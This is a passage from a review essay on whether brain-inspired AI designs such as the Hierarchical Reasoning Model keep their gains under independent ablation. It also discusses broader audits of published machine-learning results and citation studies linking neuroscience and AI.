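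*Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its design with a simpler method that needs little compute, a comparison VeriTrace lacks. The paper describes a dating and friendship app, built on a cognitive architecture, that has simulated copies of two users talk to each other to see whether they would get on. A separate model rated the matches from 1 to 5. Random matches scored 2.21, a simple formula based on personality and shared interests scored 2.82, and adding the simulated conversations raised the score to 3.08. The formula took three milliseconds and gave 70% of the total gain over random matching.

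The most thorough test of this kind used networks that vary how long they compute before answering. In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of 4 to 6 million parameters to work out the final order of five objects after a series of reorderings. Each network repeats the same processing step and, after each round, outputs a probability of stopping. Some problems were worth eight points and others one, and the score was the share of available points the network earned.

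The networks scored 0.467 when every problem got the same number of rounds. Setting the number by difficulty raised the score to 0.546, and also accounting for the points at stake raised it to 0.698. When the network's own stopping signal set the number, the score was 0.921. The signal therefore seemed to add 0.223 over any allocation decided in advance, which suggested that the network gained a lot from monitoring its own progress.

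A control requested by a reviewer led Arrabal-Campos and colleagues to a flaw in the comparison. With the stopping signal, the network's answer came from an average of its internal states after every round, weighted by the stopping probabilities. With a fixed number of rounds, the answer came from the last state alone. The part of the network that turns states into answers had trained only on averages, so it did badly with single states. The researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded runs and found that 0.383 of the stopping signal's 0.430 lead over equal allocation came from the way the answer was read.

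They then used averages throughout and gave each problem the stopping probabilities that the network had produced for a different problem. This kept the total computation the same but removed any information about which problems needed more of it. The score fell by only 0.0011, and a second shuffle lowered it by 0.0006, which is indistinguishable from zero. The network had learned a general schedule that scored 0.267 higher than a flat average, but it hardly adapted that schedule to individual problems.

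The same system has a control module inspired by the brain chemicals that regulate alertness and mood, built from equations for waves and diffusion. The researchers replaced it with a GRU, a small standard recurrent network, with the same inputs and outputs. The GRU did as well as the original module on one family of problems and slightly better on the other. The verdict on both the stopping signal and the control module is "Explained by something simpler", at least for networks of this size and for stopping signals that work by averaging. The claim for the module is based on neuroscience.

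## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations, 2025 to 2026

The networks in *Where Cognition Lives*, which repeat a processing step before they answer, resemble the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a design that had become famous a year earlier. Researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, and at Tsinghua University introduced it in June 2025 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the brain's division of labour between slow and fast regions had inspired it. HRM has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and it learned from about 1,000 tasks without earlier training. It solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's set of abstract grid puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

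Posts about HRM on X drew more than four million views. Sapient released the code, and over the next 17 months other groups tested the components of HRM and its successors. General models have since solved nearly all of the puzzles used to test HRM, but no other recent claim that cognitive science inspired an AI design has had so many independent tests.

### Slow and fast modules inside a loop

Wang and colleagues say they wanted to copy three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex form abstract representations while lower areas handle immediate detail, these areas work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine a representation repeatedly. Wang and colleagues add in a footnote that HRM's modules are abstractions and do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

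HRM turns a puzzle into a row of vectors, one for each square of the grid. It also keeps two working copies of that row, a fast state and a slow state. Two small transformers with four layers each, L and H, update them:

fast ← L(fast + slow + puzzle)

slow ← H(slow + fast)

In one pass, the fast module L runs twice and the slow module H runs once, and this sequence then repeats, for six calls in all. HRM reads its answer from H's state. Wang and colleagues describe H as a planner and L as the part that works out details. They argue that an ordinary recurrent network soon settles into a state that further steps hardly change. In HRM, each update of H's state gives L a new starting point, so the computation keeps going.

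An outer loop repeats the pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the previous pass left. During training, HRM produces an answer after every pass, and the training algorithm updates the weights immediately. Each pass applies 24 layers, so a puzzle can go through up to 384 layers in sequence.

Training a network through that many layers normally takes a lot of memory, because the algorithm has to store every intermediate state. HRM trains only through the last call of L and the last call of H in each pass, a shortcut known as the one-step gradient. Wang and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that the brain is unlikely to replay its whole history to learn, and that a theorem justifies the shortcut when the states have stopped changing.

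HRM also learns when to stop, which Wang and colleagues connect with Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. After each pass, an extra output estimates whether stopping or continuing is more likely to lead to a correct answer. The released code uses this estimate during training to move on to new puzzles sooner. In tests, HRM runs all 16 passes.

The rest of the ARC procedure has nothing to do with the brain. To solve the puzzle whose rule is to fill closed green shapes with yellow, a person studies the examples and then looks at the new grid. HRM instead receives one grid at a time, along with an identifier for the puzzle. It trains on the puzzle's examples with the same identifier, and so learns what to do with any grid that has it. It never receives the correct answer for the test grid.

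Before training, a program makes about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, mirroring, shifting and recolouring its grids, and gives each variant its own identifier. At test time, HRM solves every variant of the test grid. The program then reverses the changes in HRM's outputs and submits the two most common answers.

### A baseline that changed two things at once

The main baseline in the HRM paper was an eight-layer transformer of the same size as HRM, which was trained on the same data and answered in one pass. It scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, about half of HRM's score. Wang and colleagues credited the improvement to the hierarchical design together with learned halting. But their baseline lacked both the two-speed modules and the outer loop, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

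The gap was wider on two other tests. With 1,000 training examples for each test, HRM solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of a set of 30 × 30 mazes, while the transformer and the commercial language models solved none. The paper's abstract reports "nearly perfect performance" on both from 1,000 samples, but HRM came close to perfect on Sudoku only when it trained on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles.

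### The ARC Prize tests

The ARC Prize foundation first checked HRM's score by testing it on hidden tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the hidden tasks in the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gives HRM's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as 41%, nine points higher, which is a gap on the high side of normal. A model that had merely fitted itself to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones, so ARC Prize considered the result impressive for such a small network.

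The foundation then changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the score on the public tasks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer of equal size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer passes in training instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer passes in training instead of one | Score doubled |
| Always 16 passes in training instead of learned halting | Slightly lower, by a few points at most |
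| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same |
| 30 variants of each puzzle | Within 4% of the best score |

ARC Prize did not tune the transformer, which makes its score more impressive. The comparison also matched parameters but not compute. HRM applies 24 layers in each pass, whereas an eight-layer transformer like the one in the original paper applies eight. ARC Prize notes that the extra compute may explain part of HRM's remaining lead. With a single outer pass, the two designs performed equally well.

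*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that HRM scored 19% without the outer loop and 39.0% with it, while the plain transformer with the loop scored 35.7%. The two designs performed equally without the loop, so the loop alone accounts for about 17 of the 20 points and the two-speed modules for about three.

The loop also helped mostly during training. A network trained with 16 passes but limited to one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass. Further passes at test time added much less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that HRM succeeds because it deliberates for longer, at least on these puzzles.

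Most of HRM's score comes from training on examples from the same puzzles it is tested on. It still reached 31% when it trained only on the examples from the evaluation tasks, so ARC Prize calls the benefit of learning from other tasks limited. But the 560 tasks that ARC Prize left out supplied a quarter of the score, which is more than "limited" suggests. An earlier system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which had no brain-inspired design, scored 21% by training on the examples from one test puzzle at a time.

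Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), an MIT group that works on both brains and machines, reached the same conclusion about the modules in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers. The simplified network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Using the learned halting signal at test time did not improve accuracy.

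Ge and colleagues add that the one-step gradient closely resembles the training of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Those models also learn to go from an intermediate state straight to the finished result, without training through the whole sequence. Skipping the sequence in training is therefore weak evidence that a method is brain-like, since ordinary image generators do it too.

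### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It uses one network with two layers in place of HRM's two networks with four. In simplified form, with x for the puzzle, y for the current answer and z for working notes, the procedure is:

```
repeat up to 16 times:           # correct the weights after each round
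    repeat 3 times:              # train through the third time only
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)   # improve the notes
        y = net(y + z)           # improve the answer
```

The same network improves both the notes and the answer. The input includes the puzzle x only when the network should improve the notes, and this distinguishes the two tasks.

In this account, y is HRM's slow, high-level state and z is its fast, low-level one. Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded both states on a Sudoku and found that the slow state was the current solution, while the fast state did not correspond to a solution. A network that improves an answer needs to store the answer and how it got there, which justifies having two states without a theory of the cortex.

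Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the biological arguments in the HRM paper make it "incredibly hard to parse out why HRM is designed the way it is". The paper had no ablation table and supported the design by comparing it with experiments on mice. The theorem behind the one-step gradient applies when the states have stopped changing, but HRM makes only four calls before using this gradient, and the paper's plots show the states still changing.

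TRM's paper has an ablation table. Each row below changes one thing in the full system and gives the resulting accuracy on the hard Sudokus.

| Version | Sudoku accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| HRM's halting method | 86.1% | 5 million |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% | 10 million |
| No averaging of weights over training | 79.9% | 5 million |
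| Four layers, with fewer repeats | 79.5% | 10 million |
| Standard attention between squares | 74.7% | 7 million |
| Fewer repeats, as in HRM | 73.7% | 5 million |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% | 5 million |
| HRM itself | 55.0% | 27 million |

Restoring the one-step gradient causes by far the largest loss, lowering accuracy by 31 points. Wang and colleagues had defended the one-step gradient as closer to how a brain could learn. Splitting the network in two, as HRM does, lowers accuracy by five points and doubles the number of parameters.

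TRM scored higher with two states than with one (71.9%) or seven (77.6%). The original two-state design may therefore have been a good choice, even if the explanation for it was wrong.

The version of TRM with attention, which helps on larger grids, has 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, against 40.3% for HRM, and 85.3% on the mazes, against 74.5%. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 5.0% on the public tasks. The TRM paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in *ARC Prize 2025*.

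### How the networks reach their answers

TRM kept HRM's identifiers, puzzle variants and voting. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much these contribute, using a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released. With one answer allowed per task, the copy solved 40.00% of the public tasks with voting over 1,000 variants and 29.25% without voting. Voting added 10.75 points, more than twice the largest gain that ARC Prize attributed to HRM's two-speed modules.

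Replacing a puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one lowered accuracy to zero, although the grids and the network were unchanged. The network uses the identifier to determine which rule to apply. This does not mean that the answers had leaked, since the network never trains on them, but it does mean that neither TRM nor HRM can attempt a puzzle whose examples it has not trained on. ARC Prize had raised this limitation with HRM's developers, who replied that an earlier version, which took the examples as input alongside the new grid, worked well on larger collections of puzzles but much less well on the small ARC set.

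Roye-Azar and colleagues also decoded an answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and it did not change with further steps. They limit this finding to one trained copy of the model, tested on ARC-AGI-1, where a solution usually needs only a few transformations. Sudoku is a harder test of sustained computation.

Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate answers to Sudokus resembled a search that backs out of dead ends. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the internal state over successive passes and saw a different pattern. The error falls smoothly when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it usually stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once, or never drops. The network can get stuck in some states, where it keeps giving the same wrong solution.

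HRM also failed on very easy puzzles. When Ren and Liu blanked out one row or one square of a completed Sudoku, HRM found and kept the right solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it never found the one missing digit. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles and had not learned to leave a solved grid unchanged.

Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles fixed this problem and raised accuracy on the hard set from 54.5% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then gave the network more chances to reach a good state by relabelling the puzzle in equivalent ways and by using copies of the network saved at nearby points in training. Together these methods raised accuracy to 96.9%. None of them changed the two modules, and most of the gain came from extra test-time compute. Describing the network as guessing is also a loose comparison with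 people, but it was a better guide to what would help than describing it as planning.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested whether HRM's slow state acts as a planner. They first compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. Networks that refined their answer over 16 steps beat those that did not, and a looped transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

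Researchers also altered HRM's slow and fast states while it was running. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state after the first step lowered the share of correct squares by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the slow state holds the developing solution. On mazes, the fast state mattered more. Replacing it with one from a different maze destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid paths from the fourth step onward, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the network read out its answer. The two states do different jobs, but those jobs depend on the task, so the states are not a fixed "slow planner" and "fast worker".

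These results also bear on the comparison with mice in the HRM paper. Wang and colleagues used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a set of activity patterns spreads over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation in each direction, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a system's activity varies in. It is 4 when activity varies equally in four directions and 1 when it varies in only one. In mice, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas of the cortex as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, it was 89.95 for the slow state and 30.22 for the fast state, a factor of 2.98. In an untrained copy, the two were nearly equal.

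The separation between HRM's two modules therefore comes from training. But this does not show that the separation makes HRM better at puzzles, and Wang and colleagues say their evidence is only correlational. Networks with a single state, which cannot have this separation, do about as well on puzzles.

### What remains of the two speeds

The strongest evidence for the hierarchy comes from language modeling. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compares a language model of about 1.2 billion parameters, built from a fast and a slow module, with a looped transformer of the same size that repeats one block. The two-speed model reached an average surprise of 4.18 nats per piece of text, where lower is better, while the flat loop stayed near 7.6 in five separate runs. The two-speed model therefore gave the correct next piece a typical probability of about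 1.5%, compared with 0.05% for the flat loop.

That gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two speeds. Han's model also has gates that limit how much each step can change the state, a fixed starting state and a different way of training through the steps. The flat loop did so badly that it may have failed to train, which a gate could have prevented. An ordinary four-layer transformer with the same settings scored 4.70, slightly better than the two-speed model's 4.90. After a search over settings, the two-speed model led by 0.23, based on one run of each. Han reports all of this and does not claim that the design should replace the transformer.

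Sapient has kept the two-speed design. In May, Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters and two stacks of layers that run in a nested loop. The company says the model performs competitively after training on as little as a thousandth of the text that leading models use. The training data were structured public datasets, according to the model's download page, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*. Comparisons with other companies' models cannot show what the two speeds contribute, because the models also differ in their data and training methods.

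Two papers from late 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the two speeds. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained several of these networks with the same data and code. In one experiment, they compared two networks with equal numbers of parameters, one using the same weights for both speeds and the other using separate weights for each. Shared weights did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate weights did slightly better on Sudoku and on a test of simulated cells, and the two were almost identical on arithmetic. They conclude that an explicit hierarchy is not needed.

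Ordinary training choices had much larger effects. On the simulated-cell test, accuracy on unfamiliar cases was 63.2% when 8,192 examples were processed together, but 37.7% when the same number were processed in four smaller groups and the corrections added up. In the arithmetic test, changing only which steps the training algorithm worked back through changed accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 17.9% to 71.2%. The best setting was neither HRM's short path nor the longest one.

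Shakhvalieva and colleagues also trained a network without a loop. It solved 18.3% of Sudokus and 8.0% of mazes, while HRM solved 50.0% and 71.1%. The gap was smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where the network without a loop scored 33.5% and HRM scored 40.3%. The loop therefore matters most on puzzles that need long chains of steps. Several of the HRM and TRM scores they report match the originally published ones to the decimal, so their comparison between whole systems may be less independent than their test of shared weights.

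In November 2026 Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one. Their network, STRM, blends each new output into what it already has:

state ← (1 − a) × state + a × new output

The rate a differs across the 512 numbers, or channels, that describe each square. Channels with a rate of 1 keep only the latest output. The slowest channels have a rate of 1/49, so an output keeps 54% of its original weight 30 calls later. The network computes with all the channels, but its answer comes only from the slower half.

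With the same parameter count and compute as TRM, STRM scored 92.1% on the hard Sudokus, against 88.3% for a carefully tuned TRM. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with TRM's published score of 44.6%, and the two were about even on mazes. These figures are for the networks at the end of training.

| Version | Training Sudokus solved | New Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRM | 95.6% | 91.2% |
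| Answer read from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One rate, 1/7, for every channel | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No blending with earlier outputs | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Blending at a single rate recovers 27 of the 36 points lost without blending, and using a range of rates recovers the other nine. This is the best evidence that something in the two-speed idea helps. Glass and colleagues think blending protects against memorising, because the version without it solved almost every training puzzle but little more than half of the new ones. They explain that when an answer can form only through slowly changing channels, the network has more difficulty learning shortcuts that work only on its 1,000 training puzzles. Their explanation does not involve abstract planning, and they point out that engineers had built recurrent networks with several speeds long before HRM.

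The evidence for a range of rates comes from one kind of puzzle, two runs and a single alternative rate. A better single rate might narrow the nine-point gap. The same experiments show that small differences in this field are fragile. Two runs of TRM that differed only in their random start finished at 70.0% and 84.6%, although the best versions saved during training were within 0.3 points of each other. Glass and colleagues also found that TRM's code gave inconsistent answers to the turned and mirrored mazes in its training set. Correcting those answers and modifying the training recipe raised TRM's best maze score from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, a gain nearly as large as TRM's original lead over HRM.

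### The verdict, and what the first paper could have reported

The claim for HRM's two-speed hierarchy, which is based on neuroscience, is rated "Explained by something simpler". HRM does outperform a one-pass transformer, but a plain transformer in the same loop gets most of that gain on ARC-AGI-1, and a looped transformer with one state gets all of it on Sudoku. The narrower idea that some parts of a looped network should change more slowly than others is rated "Not separated". One ablation supports it, but the benefit may come entirely from preventing memorisation.

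The loop is judged separately because Wang and colleagues list the brain's feedback connections among their sources. Its verdict is "Named afterwards". The loop produced most of the gain, but the Universal Transformer of 2018 had already combined a looped transformer with learned halting, as ARC Prize notes, and its builders arrived at the design through engineering.

Testing the plain transformer and the two-speed network, each with and without the outer loop and matched for both size and compute, would have answered the main question in June 2025. ARC Prize's official run of HRM cost $148.50, including training, so running all four systems once would have cost about $600. Several runs of each would have shown how much of a three-point or five-point difference was luck. The paper could also have reported the score without voting and the score after training on the evaluation tasks alone,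 and clearly warned that the model cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier it did not see in training. For the comparison with mice, Wang and colleagues considered restricting the slow module's activity to fewer directions to see whether accuracy fell, but decided against it because the restriction could also disrupt training in other ways. Restricting the fast module by the same amount would have been a reasonable control.

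## Counts across many designs, from audits and citation studies

Several research groups needed more than a year to find out which part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model produced its gain. One case cannot show how often ideas borrowed from the mind improve AI designs. Most new designs might lose their gains under such close testing, wherever the idea came from. To check this, some researchers have audited whole areas, re-running many published methods under the same conditions and counting how many still beat the older standard. Most of these audits cover ideas from engineering and mathematics, so they give a rough base rate of success for ideas not drawn from the mind.

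### Re-running published gains

Lipton and Steinhardt listed four bad habits in machine-learning papers, including failing to identify where a gain comes from. They wrote that researchers often propose several changes at once without testing them separately, when sometimes a single change accounts for the whole improvement. They argued from examples and did not count how many papers do this.

A later case from reinforcement learning fits their description. PPO, a popular method from 2017, was thought to outperform its predecessor, TRPO, because it limits the size of each update in a simpler way. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT compared the two methods' code and found that most of its lead came from extras in PPO's code, such as rescaling the rewards, that the PPO paper had treated as minor details.

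Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom published the audit of language models that Lipton and Steinhardt cited. They compared the LSTM with two newer designs, one invented by people and the other found by a program that searched through thousands of possibilities. They gave all three the same number of parameters and let an automatic tuner choose the settings. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard set of newspaper text, with 24 million parameters each, the best LSTM scored 58.3, the network found by search 59.7 and the other 62.2. The scores originally reported for the two newer designs were about 64 and 65, so tuning improved both by three or four points, and it improved the LSTM enough to beat them.

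Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google ran a similar test on GANs, image generators that learn through a contest between two networks. They tuned seven versions, two of them from the original 2014 paper. With enough tuning and fresh starts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the better of the two originals. Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig compared 15 optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors, in more than 50,000 training runs. No newer optimiser consistently beat Adam, which dates from 2014.

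Recommendation systems did worse still. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods presented at leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers bought, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

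In 2020 Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tested 14 ways of training a network to place similar pictures close together, including two older methods as standards. They found that earlier comparisons had often been unfair. Some papers had given a new method a stronger network than its rivals, and many had used the test results to choose which version of their network to report. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one without using the test pictures. On photographs of birds, a network trained with the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, ranked a picture of the same species first about 68% of the time, slightly more often than with any of the newer methods. On photographs of cars, the best newer methods led by about four points. The newer methods did bring gains on some tests, but much smaller ones than had been published.

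Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google carried out the largest audit of the transformer in 2021. They rebuilt several dozen published changes to it in one body of code, trained every version on the same text and tested them on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. They asked the inventors of a dozen of the changes whether the new versions were faithful, and those who replied confirmed that they were. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The team suspected that many of the original gains depended on details of the inventors' code.

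The changes that did help were mostly small. Noam Shazeer had proposed several of them a year earlier, as new versions of the simple function inside each layer, and many large language models now use them. He offered no theory of why they worked, either from the study of the mind or from mathematics, and wrote, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

| Audit | Newer methods tested | Methods that kept their gain |
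|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, recurrent networks | 2 | None on newspaper text |
| Lucic and colleagues, GANs | 5 | None consistently |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, recommendation | 18, of which 7 could be re-run | 1 against simple methods, none consistently against a tuned linear model |
| Musgrave and colleagues, image similarity | 12 | None on all three image sets; several on one or two |
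| Schmidt and colleagues, optimisers | Most of the 15 | None consistently against Adam |
| Narang and colleagues, transformer changes | Several dozen | A handful |

These rows can't be combined into a single percentage because each audit used its own standard for success. A method that wins on two of three tests has kept part of its gain, and one that doesn't win consistently may still have a useful advantage on particular problems. Still, a new method that comes from engineering seems to have well under a 50% chance of keeping its published lead when someone tunes its rivals properly.

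This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a system, none of them truly better than the original, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will on average look about 1.9 points better than the original. If the team publishes that variant and runs the original only once, with settings from an old paper, the table will show a respectable gain that will usually disappear when the experiment is rerun.

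### Whether borrowed ideas fare worse

Researchers have audited a few groups of mind-inspired methods in the same way, including curiosity-based novelty bonuses, five routing algorithms for capsule networks and five methods of debate between models. Few of these methods consistently outperformed simple alternatives, and few child-inspired entries placed well in the BabyLM contest.

Another audit concerns how networks overwrite what they learned from old tasks as they learn new ones. In 2017 two groups proposed methods that protect the weights most important for old tasks, and both compared this with how the brain seems to stabilise its synapses, the connections between neurons. One method, elastic weight consolidation, came from DeepMind, and Hassabis and colleagues present it as an example of neuroscience guiding AI.

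Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested both methods in 2019 on handwritten digits, which the network learned two at a time in five stages. When the tester told the network which pair a digit came from, an ordinary network got about 87% right after all five stages, and one with elastic weight consolidation got about 99%. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, both methods scored about 20%, the same as no protection. A network that remembers only the last pair would get that score. Methods that mixed old examples, or imitations of them, into the training scored above 90%.

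That result counts against synaptic protection but favours replay, which also has a counterpart in the brain. Since neuroscience offers a rationale for both methods, an engineer could not have used it to choose between them. Replay can also be justified without reference to the hippocampus, because mixing old examples with new ones makes training more like the ordinary kind, in which all the examples arrive together. The verdict on synaptic protection is "Not separated". The method helps when the network knows which task it faces, but van de Ven and Tolias did not test whether its resemblance to synapses matters, and a statistical argument leads to the same method.

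Ideas borrowed from cognitive science do not seem to fare worse than engineers' ideas. In audits, most ideas of both kinds lose most of their gains, and the samples are far too small to detect a modest difference. If 10% of one kind and 20% of the other kept their gains, a study would need about 200 ideas of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The audits of mind-inspired methods cover perhaps two dozen. Methods in the same family also share a flaw, so five debate methods are hardly five independent trials.

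The engineering audits by Musgrave and Narang tested refinements of methods that already worked, whereas many borrowed ideas, such as capsules or a separate memory, were attempts to replace the standard method, which is harder. The engineering audits also leave out original breakthroughs such as the transformer, and nobody counts engineers' failed attempts to replace it. A fair comparison would assess refinements and replacements separately.

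Auditors tend to pick areas where progress looks suspicious, which lowers the survival rate in both groups, perhaps more for methods advertised as brain-like.

### How often papers test their parts

Audits matter partly because researchers often don't separate the sources of their own gains. In 2020 Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT surveyed 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and about another quarter compared it with only one. Reviewers in that area were accepting papers that gave readers little basis for judging how much the new methods improved on earlier ones.

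In 2025 and 2026 the omissions are often subtler. Most of the chain-of-thought comparisons that Ariel and colleagues checked lacked a baseline truly free of reasoning, and most debate studies copied the usual arrangement without comparing it with alternatives. These papers contain experiments, often many, but not the one needed to separate the proposed cause from other possible causes.

Counting the papers with a section called "ablation" would therefore measure how customary such sections are more than how well papers establish the cause of a gain. The items on the NeurIPS paper checklist cover error bars, computing resources and settings, but do not include an ablation. Even a careful ablation can leave the cause of a gain unclear, as VeriTrace's did.

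Some researchers hope that AI systems will plan these tests. AblationBench, published by Talor Abramovich and Gal Chechik in 2025, measures how well they can do this on two tasks. In the first, with 83 cases, a model reads the description of a method and proposes ablations, which another model compares with those reported in the paper. In the second, with 350 cases, the model reads a whole paper and looks for a missing ablation that human reviewers had asked for. The best system at the time recovered about three in ten of the ablations. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

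AblationBench gives a planner credit only for proposing what the researchers did, a limit that stronger models will not remove. If the researchers removed their own components one at a time and never tried a matched baseline, the planner earns nothing for proposing one. The first task would have had no answers to check against for a paper without an ablation table, like the one that introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Outsiders who did not believe that paper's explanation ran the test that settled most of the case, putting a plain transformer inside the same loop. The second task is closer to what they did, because it uses reviewers' complaints, which show what sceptics wanted to see.

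### Counting citations

Citations offer another way to measure influence across thousands of papers. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), published in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Duarte finds that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the recent achievements of AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

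One item in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection describes a program that tracks mice and labels their social behaviour. A laboratory that uses such a program will cite machine-learning papers without adopting any theory of how mice think. Citations of this kind show that AI is useful to neuroscientists as a tool. The stronger claim that neuroscientists have taken their ideas about the brain from AI needs different evidence.

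If AI researchers mostly cite classical ideas, such as the adjustable synapse or the layout of the visual cortex, then a steady number of citations could reflect discoveries made 60 years ago. Such citations are weak evidence that new research on the brain will lead to new AI designs.

The magazine published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One points out that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is rising, which its headline calls "a substantial footprint". That number can rise even as the share of AI papers shrinks. If 100 of 1,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 1,000 of 50,000 did years later, the number would have grown tenfold while the share fell from 10% to 2%. The share is the better guide to how much the field as a whole depends on the brain, while the number is more useful for judging whether a community of researchers exists that could produce the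 next convolutional network.

The same commentary notes that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain. This argument is weaker, because a resemblance may arise from copying the brain, from similar solutions to the same problem, or from people looking for a parallel after the design succeeded. For example, attention in language models got its psychological name only after Bahdanau had built it.

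The second commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Several prominent AI researchers trained in psychology or neuroscience, which would not show up as a citation in a paper about a new network. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, was a psychologist. So was David Rumelhart, whose 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and Rich Sutton's was in psychology. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind.

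However, researchers trained in psychology also use ideas from other fields. Hinton's psychology led to capsule networks, which brought no lasting gain, while backpropagation is an application of the chain rule from calculus that others had already derived. Training in psychology might also help indirectly by making someone willing to persist with neural networks when most engineers had given up on them. That would be an important influence, but it affects what researchers choose to study and gives no reason to expect a particular design to work because the brain has something like it.

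Citation counts also miss influence because an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. An engineer who adds a convolutional layer from a software library has no need to cite Hubel and Wiesel. Counts can overstate influence too, since a paper may cite brain research in its opening and then describe a system that uses nothing from it. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read the papers and judge what the cited work contributed to the design.

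### Which field taught the other

Hassabis and colleagues wrote the best-known case for neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI in 2017. They trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas about the brain and behaviour, and argue that many recent advances also drew on neuroscience, sometimes without saying so. They want AI to take inspiration from the brain's algorithms and do not expect engineers to copy biological detail. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, examined the same history in 2024. He accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but concludes that "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction".

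Funding for AI research depends partly on how well cognitive science predicts which designs work. Gershman notes that DeepMind began with the principle that building intelligent systems and understanding the brain are one project, and that companies, governments and charities have since funded institutes on the same assumption. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in research that combines the two.

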